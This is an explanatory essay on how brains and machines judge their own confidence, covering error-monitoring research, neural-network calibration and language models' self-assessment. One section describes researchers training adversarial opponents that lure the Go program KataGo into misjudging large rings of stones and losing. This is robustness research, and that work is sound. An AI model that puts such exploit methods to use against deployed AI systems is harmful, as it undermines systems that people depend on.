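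*Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite dissociation. Volunteers had to identify the middle letter in a row and knew that the letters on either side always pointed to a wrong answer. On some trials there was no middle letter. Someone who accidentally responded to the outer letters could tell that this was an error without knowing the right answer. Most volunteers were able to report such errors, and their brains produced the error positivity with no error-related negativity. A machine could use the same method, as when a program that calculates someone's age as 230 rejects the result without knowing the true age.

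### Animals and infants that decline a question

Researchers usually measure confidence by asking people how sure they are. Animals and infants can't say, so the most common test for them lets them skip a trial. In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues described a dolphin that had learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to classify.

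Yeung and Summerfield describe a study by Roozbeh Kiani and a colleague in which monkeys reported the direction of moving dots by looking at one of two targets. Only correct answers earned a reward. On some trials, the monkeys could instead opt out by choosing a third target, which gave a smaller but certain reward. They chose this sure bet when the motion was weak or ambiguous. By Chow's rule, the larger the sure reward, the more confident a monkey should be before it answers.

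Infants can also show doubt. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment where 18-month-olds pointed to one of two boxes to find a hidden toy. The infants searched longer when they had chosen the correct box. When they could ask a parent for help, they did so mainly on trials where they were likely to be wrong. In another task, one-year-olds who looked the wrong way showed an error-related negativity.

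A sceptic can explain the dolphin's behaviour without any self-assessment. Tones just below 2,100 hertz had brought fewer rewards, so the dolphin may have learned to treat them as a third category with its own paddle. It would then be making a first-order judgement about the tone. The same objection applies to the monkeys, because they can see that the motion is weak.

Some experiments avoid the problem by holding difficulty constant. Researchers recorded from neurons in rats that had chosen between two odours and were waiting to learn whether they would get a reward. The neurons fired differently after correct choices and errors, even when the choices were equally difficult. The infants' searching also depended on whether their choice was correct, so a reaction to the difficulty of the stimulus cannot easily explain either result.

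These findings still don't show that a separate process monitors the decision. The rat neurons' activity matched a simple model in which evidence for each odour accumulates in its own tally, and confidence is the gap between the tallies when the choice is made. Kiani and his colleague also argued that their monkeys needed no separate monitor, because the neurons that accumulated evidence for the choice also encoded confidence in it. But Dehaene and colleagues cite studies in which inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, impaired second-order judgements without affecting performance on the task itself. At least some confidence judgements therefore seem to need additional processes.

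A confidence estimate that comes straight from the evidence behind a choice would still help a machine decide when to abstain, but the machine could not use it to recognize that a choice it had just made was probably wrong.

### Three models of confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compared three models of a system that chooses between two options and then estimates the probability that it chose correctly. This estimate is a second-order judgement in all three models, but they differ in the evidence it uses.

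Suppose that dots are moving either left or right, with equal probability. The system receives a noisy number, x, which averages +1 when they move right and −1 when they move left, with a standard deviation of 1. It answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" otherwise, and it will be correct about 84% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the dots are moving right:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

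In the *first-order model*, the system bases both its answer and its confidence on x. If x is 0.2, it answers "right" with 60% confidence, and if x is −0.2, it answers "left" with the same confidence. Its confidence can never fall below 50%, because any evidence that favoured the other answer would have changed the answer.

In the *post-decisional model*, another sample arrives after the response. Suppose x was 0.2 and the system answered "right", but the new sample is −0.7. The total is now −0.5, and the formula gives a 27% probability that the dots are moving right. The system has already answered "right", so its confidence in that answer is 27%, which means it has detected a probable error.

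In the *second-order model*, one noisy sample determines the answer and a separate one informs the confidence estimate. The part of the system that estimates confidence has no direct access to the first sample. It uses the second sample, the answer given and the usual reliability of the system's answers to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, much as a person would judge someone else's answer. If the second sample favours the other option strongly enough, confidence falls below 50%.

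Fleming and Daw show that the simpler models are special cases of this one. If the two samples are always identical, the second-order model becomes the first-order model and can no longer detect errors.

Their simulations also show that the first-order model reproduces a familiar finding, that people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even on equally difficult questions. In the model, a wrong answer usually comes from a sample only just on the wrong side of zero, where confidence is low. The finding therefore cannot decide between the models, although Yeung and Summerfield had counted it against several in which confidence depends only on the evidence behind the choice. Error detection and changes of mind are better evidence, because they cannot occur in the first-order model.

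Only the second-order model predicts that giving an answer should itself affect confidence. Because the answer reveals something about the hidden evidence behind it, people who rate their confidence after responding should be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They should also be less confident overall. Fleming and Daw checked this against a published experiment in which volunteers decided whether a word solved an anagram. Those who rated their confidence after deciding were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who rated it beforehand. They were also less confident, but not statistically significantly so. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which knowing one's response improved the ratings. Overall confidence fell in only one of them, so the evidence for that effect is mixed.

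### An actor and a monitor

A simplified example shows how much a second source of evidence can add. An actor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A monitor works out its own answers and gets 80 right, and its errors are independent of the actor's.

| | Monitor right | Monitor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actor right | 56 | 14 |
| Actor wrong | 24 | 6 |

The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 62 questions. The actor is right on 56 of these, so confidence in its answer should be 56/62, or 90%. They disagree on the other 38 questions, and the actor is right on only 14 of them, so confidence should be 14/38, or 37%. Because this is below 50%, the system flags an error whenever they disagree. It catches 24 of the actor's 30 errors and raises 14 false alarms.

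The monitor is right more often, but it would still make 20 errors if it answered all 100 questions. A system that answers only when the monitor agrees makes 6 errors, and it can pass the 38 questions on which they disagree to someone else. The monitor may also be too slow to act first, as in the two-circuit explanation of human slips.

The monitor's independence from the actor matters as much as its accuracy. If both make the same errors, they always agree, so confidence stays at 70% on every question and the monitor adds no information. If the monitor is still right 80 times but all 20 of its errors fall on questions the actor also gets wrong, it catches only 10 of the actor's 30 errors, though without false alarms. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the share of detected errors likewise falls as the evidence behind the answer and the evidence behind the confidence become more alike.

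An independent monitor that is less accurate than the actor can still help. If the monitor is right 60% of the time, its disagreement lowers confidence in the actor's answer from 70% to 61%. Disagreement from a less accurate monitor is never enough to flag an error, but it identifies answers more worth checking.

The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the actor's ability, or it can miss errors despite a good error signal. If it wrongly estimates that the actor is right 90% of the time, it will flag no error when the two disagree, because it will calculate a 69% chance that the actor is right. The true figure is 37%. Fleming and Daw found that mistaken estimates of this kind are enough to produce the patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence that psychologists observe in people.

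In this example, meta-d′ is more than twice the ordinary d′. Psychologists calculate d′ from the rate at which someone says "yes" when the answer is yes and the rate at which they say "yes" when it is no. They convert each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve and subtract the second from the first. If the actor is equally good at both kinds of question, the rates are 70% and 30%, and d′ is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. The monitor accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. To judge its own answers this well, a first-order system would need a d′ of about 2.7, which would mean answering 91% of the questions correctly. The meta-d′ is therefore about 2.7.

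In a first-order model, meta-d′ can't exceed d′, because confidence is based on the same evidence as the answer. A higher value suggests that confidence also reflects further evidence, although errors in estimating meta-d′ can produce one too. Charles and colleagues found such values in the experiment with hidden digits, especially under time pressure. Volunteers who had seen the digit judged their answers better than the accuracy of those answers would have predicted. When they had to respond quickly to digits they had not seen, their answers were no better than guesses, yet they could still tell correct answers from errors slightly better than chance. Because no error-related negativity appeared on those trials, the researchers proposed that the brain has a second, less precise way of assessing its confidence.

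### Networks that bet on other networks

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical connections, which training adjusts step by step. In 2010, Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans trained one network to do a task and a second to monitor it. The second network received information from the first and learned to bet on whether the first network's answer was right.

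Psychologists use the same kind of bet with people. After each answer, a volunteer bets a large or small sum that it is right. Someone who answers well but bets no more on right answers than on wrong ones seems to have knowledge without knowing they have it. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* summarises the three researchers' simulations of three situations in which people show this gap. One was blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can locate objects they say they cannot see. Another was a gambling task in which players gradually learn which decks of cards pay best. In the third, people learn to recognise strings of letters that follow hidden rules, often without being able to state the rules.

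In the simulations, the second network's bets improved gradually as the first network learned its task. This makes sense because a monitor cannot learn to distinguish good answers from bad ones until the system it monitors produces some of each, and its internal activity differs between them. The result also suggests how a system could become skilled before it can judge its own skill well.

Garris and Wilson had already used a second network to accept or reject the output of a character reader. Their purpose was practical, while Pasquali and his colleagues wanted to explain how people come to know what they know, but the two designs have the same limit. The monitor gets all its information from the first network, so it has no independent evidence about the question. It can learn which patterns of activity usually go with errors, but if an error produces the same activity as a correct answer,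 the monitor will treat it as correct. It also has to be trained on examples that someone has marked right or wrong, even if it can work without them afterwards.

### A car that would know its limits

By 2017, neural networks could translate text, recognise faces and beat the best human players at the board game Go. Dehaene and colleagues asked what these systems still lacked compared with the human brain. They separated two functions that people tend to group together under the word "consciousness". The first is *global availability*, which means that a piece of information reaches the whole system, so any part can use it. The second is *self-monitoring*, which they also call metacognition.

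Their main example is a car with a fuel warning light. When the light comes on, nothing else in the car responds. The engine burns fuel at the same rate, and the car drives past petrol stations even if its navigation system has them on the map. Global availability would let the navigation system use the warning to plan a stop.

With self-monitoring, the car would also keep a record of its abilities and limits. The record would include its location, its rate of fuel use, and the fact that it had a map showing petrol stations. It would also list the car's subprograms and estimate each one's probability of succeeding at various tasks, and the car would update these estimates when a part failed. If the location sensor became unreliable, for example, the car could give less weight to the route it had planned. A fuel gauge alone is not self-monitoring in this sense, because it doesn't measure how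 well the car's programs are working.

Either function can exist without the other. Typists slow down after hitting a wrong key even when they have not consciously noticed the mistake, so self-monitoring can use information they cannot report. A false memory can come vividly to mind and be available for speech and planning without any accurate sense of how reliable it is. Having both functions also helps people make decisions together. Two people can decide better jointly than either would alone if each can estimate their own confidence and report it to the other.

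Dehaene and colleagues thought that research had neglected a part of self-monitoring called *reality monitoring*, the ability to tell whether a mental image came from the senses or from the brain itself. People need it because seeing and imagining use some of the same brain areas. Researchers have linked hallucinations in schizophrenia to failures of reality monitoring. A machine that generates images or predictions faces a similar problem if it stores them alongside its observations. If a robot predicts that a cup is on the table and later treats that prediction as a memory of seeing one, it may reach for a cup that isn't there.

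They suggested adversarial training as a possible starting point. In this method, one network generates examples, such as pictures of faces, and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Engineers usually discard the second network after training, however, so the finished generator has no such check on its own output.

They judged most machines of the time to be "devoid of any self-monitoring", but listed a few exceptions. Some programs calculated with probabilities throughout and so kept track of how likely they were to be correct. Others used a second network to predict the performance of the first. PathNet, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, tracked which routes through its network worked best for a task and reused them. Some robots monitored their own learning progress to choose what to practise next.

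This verdict fits the idea that designers can leave out self-monitoring when a problem is well specified, as Go is. But Rabbitt's volunteers also had a well-specified task, and they monitored themselves anyway. A likely reason is that people often have to act with little or late feedback outside the laboratory, and they bring the habits they form there to any task. A network trained on a single task has no other experience to draw on.

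Dehaene and colleagues also argued that a machine with both functions would behave as though it were conscious, and that consciousness may be nothing more than such computations. In a letter to *Science* in January 2018, Olivia Carter and colleagues objected that neither function is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that the objection assumed the point in dispute. Dehaene and Lionel Naccache returned to the subject in a 2026 commentary.

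Carter and colleagues also disputed the verdict on machines, pointing out that many AI systems already produced confidence estimates. Ordinary image classifiers, for example, assign a probability to every possible label. But such a classifier normally answers with the label it rates most probable, so its confidence is what Fleming and Daw call first-order. It can show that an answer is doubtful, but never that another answer would have been better.

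## 2012 to 2021: neural networks scored only on being right

In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and such networks soon dominated computer vision research. Programs in the contest sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and were ranked by how often they were wrong. A program's confidence had no effect on its score, so mistaking a wolf for a husky lost the same mark at 99% confidence as at 35%. A blank answer would have lost that mark too, so under Chow's rule a program should always answer.

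Training these networks did take confidence into account, because it reduces a penalty that is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right label. The penalty is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. With unlimited data, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities are accurate, so a network trained this way ought to be well calibrated. In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks typically were, at least on questions with two possible answers.

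### Why larger networks became overconfident

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues checked whether this was still true. They trained networks to classify images and documents, then computed each network's expected calibration error on examples left out of its training.

Most networks had a calibration error of between 4% and 10%. The contrast between older and modern networks was clearest on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had a calibration error of 4.9%. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5%, mostly because it was overconfident. The contrast was much weaker on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. LeNet's calibration error there was 3.0%, and the modern networks' calibration errors ranged from 3.3% to 4.6%.

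The training penalty helps explain the overconfidence. Once a network labels almost every training picture correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Raising its confidence in a correct label from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.11 to 0.01. A large network can do this for nearly all its training pictures, but it still makes mistakes on new ones with the same high confidence.

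Guo and colleagues saw a network become more overconfident during one training run on CIFAR-100. Late in the run, the penalty for its predictions on new pictures rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A researcher choosing by accuracy alone would have kept the later, more overconfident version.

Guo and colleagues found a similar conflict with weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's connections from growing too strong. Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well beyond the amount that was best for accuracy. The top ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years. The researchers did not claim to have proved what caused the overconfidence, but their results show that choosing networks by accuracy could make their confidence less reliable. This supports the idea that designers neglect self-monitoring when the test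 does not require it.

### Temperature scaling

The remedy that worked best was very simple. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it gives each label a score. It then raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T, called the temperature:

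probability of a label = e^(its score / T) / sum of e^(score / T) over all labels

Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 4, "dog" 1 and "fox" 0. Without scaling, T is 1 and raising e to each score gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "cat" gets 54.6/58.3, or 94%. When T is 2, the scores are halved to 2, 0.5 and 0, the powers are 7.4, 1.6 and 1, and "cat" gets 74%.

Developers choose T using labelled examples kept out of training, which takes a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible method that adjusted thousands of numbers increased the CIFAR-100 error to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of the small set of examples used to tune it. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) still described temperature scaling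 as popular and used it as the main benchmark for a new method.

The network's answer is "cat" at either temperature, so adjusting the temperature changes its reported confidence but not its accuracy. The change can still matter to a user. If declining to answer is a fifth as bad as making an error, Chow's threshold is 80%, and the machine should answer at 94% confidence but decline at 74%.

However, temperature scaling does little to improve discrimination. When there are only two labels, it does not change the ranking of answers by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. It also requires examples with known answers, which the developer uses to measure the network's average overconfidence and correct for it. This correction gives the network no new way to detect a particular mistake.

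### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. A photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. More training would not reduce it, so the system should request a better photograph. The photograph may instead be sharp but show a breed that was missing from the training data. Researchers call this *epistemic* uncertainty, and the system can reduce it by consulting an expert or training on more examples.

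A single probability of 50% could reflect either kind. One way to separate them is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) and tested it on ImageNet, among other problems. The example below uses five networks.

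| Photograph | Probability of "cat" from each network | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% |
| Sharp, unknown breed | 95%, 90%, 50%, 10%, 5% | 50% |

Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, puts numbers on the difference. It is 1 bit for an even choice between two labels and zero for a certain answer. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual networks + disagreement between them

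The total uncertainty is 1 bit for both photographs. For the blurred one, each network has an uncertainty of 1 bit and the networks agree. For the unknown breed, the networks' own uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, and disagreement between them accounts for the other 0.5.

Training five networks takes five times as much computing as training one. Dropout sampling, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one network. During training, dropout switches off some of a network's units at random at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally leave all the units on after training, but Gal and Ghahramani kept switching units off at random and ran the same input through the network many times. Each run uses a slightly different network, so the spread of the answers indicates uncertainty, as disagreement does in an ensemble.

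Both methods can miss an error that all the versions share. Members of an ensemble usually have the same design and training data, and dropout produces its versions from a single network. The versions are therefore much less independent than the monitor that caught most of the actor's mistakes in the earlier example.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier that tells cats from dogs by weight shows how every version of a system can make the same confident mistake. Suppose its score for "dog" is the animal's weight in kilograms minus 7, and its score for "cat" is zero. It labels a 5-kilogram animal a cat with 88% confidence, which is reasonable, but it also labels a 500-kilogram horse a dog with almost 100% confidence.

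The classifier has to divide 100% between the two labels it was trained on, and neither fits a horse. Its score also keeps growing as the animal gets heavier, although it has learned nothing about animals of that size. Temperature scaling would not help, because halving a score of 493 still gives a confidence of almost 100%. An ensemble would not help either if its members put the boundary at slightly different weights between 6 and 8 kilograms, because they would all answer "dog".

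Image networks are much more complicated, but they too must divide 100% among familiar labels, and their training does not penalise high confidence on kinds of input it never included. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used low confidence as a sign that an input was unfamiliar. This works when the network is unsure, but it would miss the horse, which the network labels with high confidence. Temperature scaling has a related weakness, because Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to choose T came from the same source as those the network would later be given.

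### Go programs that were sure of winning

This problem can arise even in a game with complete rules. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, a free program much stronger than any human, learned the game mostly by playing against itself. Its network estimates which moves are promising and how likely it is to win, and a search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Like a chess program's odds, this chance of winning is a first-order judgement, but it also expresses how confident the program is in the result.

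Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent learned which moves led to wins by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of the program. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to outplay the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the opponent plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

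The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. In the games it lost, KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that the estimate could stay high many moves after KataGo's position had become hopeless. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer.

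David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the cause is an ordinary gap in training. In comments on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he suggested that the network counts liberties by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbours. This works for groups that branch like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again, so the group looks safer than it is. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training did little to push the network towards a better method. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. After a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games were started from positions with rings, its evaluation of many such positions improved dramatically within two months.

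Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well such repairs work. The extra training protected KataGo against the original opponent, but a newly trained opponent used a slightly different ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another opponent exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones because it failed to account for a rule against repeating positions. The researchers also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. This version learned to beat every opponent from the earlier rounds, but a new opponent won 81% of games against it at a moderate search depth and only 4% at a greater depth.

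Wu partly blamed the network's design, in which information spreads only between neighbouring points at each step. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program lost 78% of games to a retrained opponent that also used rings. This is evidence against the design being the main cause, but it fits the rest of Wu's explanation, since the transformer also learned from self-play, where rings are rare. KataGo has officially supported transformers since July 2026, and this result is a reason to test them for the same weakness.

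KataGo misjudged the rings because of a gap in its training. Its confidence gave no warning because that confidence came from the same faulty judgement. Ordinary testing was unlikely to expose the problem. If rings occur in one game in 1,000 and KataGo is completely wrong about every one of them, its average calibration changes by only about a tenth of a percentage point. *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a 2024 news article that Scientific American reprinted, quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

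Go therefore only partly supports the claim about well-specified problems. KataGo became superhuman without reliably recognising when a position was beyond its experience, and its usual opponents never exposed this weakness. But its developers did find one kind of self-monitoring useful. KataGo's documentation describes a feature, added in June 2021, in which the network predicts how far its evaluation will differ from the search's evaluations over the next few turns. The search then gives less weight to evaluations with a large predicted error. Together with another change to the search, this made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 61% of games against the previous version.

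This second-order estimate is poorly suited to detecting the danger of a ring. The network learns it by comparing its evaluations with later ones from its own games, so a mistake that lasts for dozens of moves produces no discrepancy to learn from. An opponent trained to look for mistakes can find them, but over the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

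## From 2022: language models asked how sure they are

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, and people can also ask it how sure it is of an answer. It learns to predict text by assigning a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next in a passage. As with image classifiers, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, in this case the token that came next.

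### Calibration from predicting text

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why this penalty can produce good calibration. If a model gives certain continuations a probability of 70% but they turn out to be right only 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.696, treating everything else as a single alternative. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which is plausible but only partly proven.

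Image classifiers became overconfident under this penalty once they had learned to label their training pictures correctly. Language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, which probably protects them from the same problem. They can't memorise most of the text, so overconfidence keeps increasing their penalty.

Predicting the next token is a well-specified problem, yet it encourages accurate confidence because the score depends on the model's confidence. The ImageNet ranking gave no such encouragement because it counted only errors. Whether a problem encourages accurate confidence therefore seems to depend more on how it is scored than on whether it is well specified.

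However, a token's probability is not the same as confidence in an answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" 30% and "The capital of France is Paris" 15%. No reply has a probability above 50%, although the model is 95% likely to name Paris. A model also learns to predict what people write, and people often repeat mistakes, so a popular misconception can have a high probability.

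### The 2022 experiments

Lettered multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because one token, such as "B", stands for a whole answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used this format to test models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

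The researchers then had each model answer a question, showed it the question and its own answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" is called P(True). Because the model assesses a finished answer, P(True) can fall below 50% and indicate a probable error, unlike confidence in Fleming and Daw's first-order model.

Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also helped, especially when the answers were short. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones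 it rates as most plausible.

Another experiment tested whether a model could predict its success before answering, like the quiz contestants who sense that they know an answer before they recall it. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded how often it was right. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict that success rate from the question alone, calling the prediction P(IK), for "I know". The table gives the AUROC for two versions of the largest model, the first trained only on trivia and the second also on the arithmetic, story and programming tasks. Neither was trained on the maths word problems.

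| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained version could tell which sums it would get right, but its probabilities for them were poorly calibrated. Its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194 and fell to 0.042 with the wider training. P(IK) also responded to new information. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

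A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same design but different training text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right (46% versus 41% for the first model, 48% versus 41% for the second). P(IK) therefore seems to measure mostly general difficulty, with a small part specific to the model. Later experiments tested more directly whether such reports reflect self-access.

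### What post-training does to confidence

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people prefer. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it described the base model as highly calibrated and acknowledged that post-training had reduced its calibration. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so those scores alone would not have revealed the loss.

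The change follows from how rewards work. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. If each right answer earns one point and the model chooses A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time, and a model gives it with probability p. The average reward is highest when p is 1, so the reward pushes the model towards always answering A. The penalty used in training to predict text is lowest when p is 0.7. After enough reward training, the model gives A a probability close to 100%, even though A is still right only 70% of the time.

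Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on three versions of one small model, Mistral 7B. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further, with the same text-prediction penalty, to imitate example replies. The third version, which had also been trained on people's preferences between replies using a different kind of objective, was much worse calibrated.

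*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after post-training. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. The table shows the models' average calibration error, with the post-trained models tested in their usual chat format.

| How confidence was obtained | Before post-training | After post-training |
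|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 6% | 22% |
| P(True) | 10% | 29% |
| Stated percentage | 39% | 61% |

These errors are large partly because the researchers measured confidence in all four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that expressed 100% confidence in every option would have an error of 75%. The smallest Gemma model's stated percentages had an error of 71% after post-training, so it expressed high confidence in almost every option.

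*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that post-training improved both calibration and discrimination in Qwen3, one of the families in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement, since a model can endorse wrong options too readily even when it would never choose them itself. Calibration also differs between model generations. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when the models gave an answer a probability of about 96%, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

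Post-training seems to damage calibration more than discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired an early assistant's calibration on three tests by setting its temperature to 2.5, which only makes the probabilities less extreme. Liu and colleagues describe a comparison of Llama 3 models in which d′ and meta-d′ were nearly the same before and after post-training.

Developers can make such a repair without an answer key by using a base model as a guide. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model to reduce the calibration error of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, from 21.2% to 7.0%. Other researchers have changed the rewards to favor calibrated answers.

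### Word probabilities and stated numbers

Confidence can be read from token probabilities, but some companies do not provide them. An alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This can be done with any chatbot, and users can understand the reply without technical knowledge.

The numbers tend to be coarse, however. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 75% of the replies on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. If most answers share the same few ratings, many right and wrong answers will have the same rating, which limits how well the ratings can separate them. A scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better results.

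In their review, Steyvers and Peters conclude that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that, after post-training, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Both findings can be true, because a well-calibrated system can still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, as system A was.

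Steyvers and Peters suggest that post-training also discourages models from expressing doubt in ordinary language, because the people who rate replies tend to prefer confident ones. This matters because users rely heavily on phrases such as "I'm not sure". They may also trust an answer more just because it is longer.

Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers either as their own earlier replies or as suggestions from the user. On average, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and stated percentages were 18 points higher. Presenting answers as the user's reduced the average calibration error by 10 points for P(True) and 18 for stated percentages. This change is easy to make, but lowering every rating would also reduce an overconfident model's calibration error,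 so the improvement doesn't show that the models became better at identifying their mistakes.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Language models choose each token partly at random, so their replies can vary. Steyvers and Peters point out that this method resembles a theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the answers that come to mind are consistent.

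Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement. If a model names the same river in ten differently worded sentences, a measure based on wording treats them as ten different answers. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues applied to language models in a 2024 paper, groups the replies by meaning first. If p is the share of replies in each group, then

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all groups)

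The table shows invented results for three questions, each asked ten times.

| Question | Replies grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which river flows through Vienna? | Danube 8, Rhine 2 | 0.72 bits |
| When did a little-known bridge open? | 1871 4, 1873 3, 1869 2, 1880 1 | 1.85 bits |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 10 | 0 bits |

If all ten replies about Vienna had different wording, the entropy without grouping would be 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten replies. Grouping reduces it to 0.72 bits, which correctly suggests that the model is fairly sure. The replies about the bridge are scattered, so a system using this measure should look up the date or decline to answer.

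The third question shows a kind of error the method cannot detect. The capital is Canberra, but the model answers Sydney every time, so its semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a fact it has learned perfectly. Asking a hundred times would not help. Ensembles of image classifiers have the same weakness when all their members make the same error. Liu and colleagues cite research that found such confident errors across different models and tasks.

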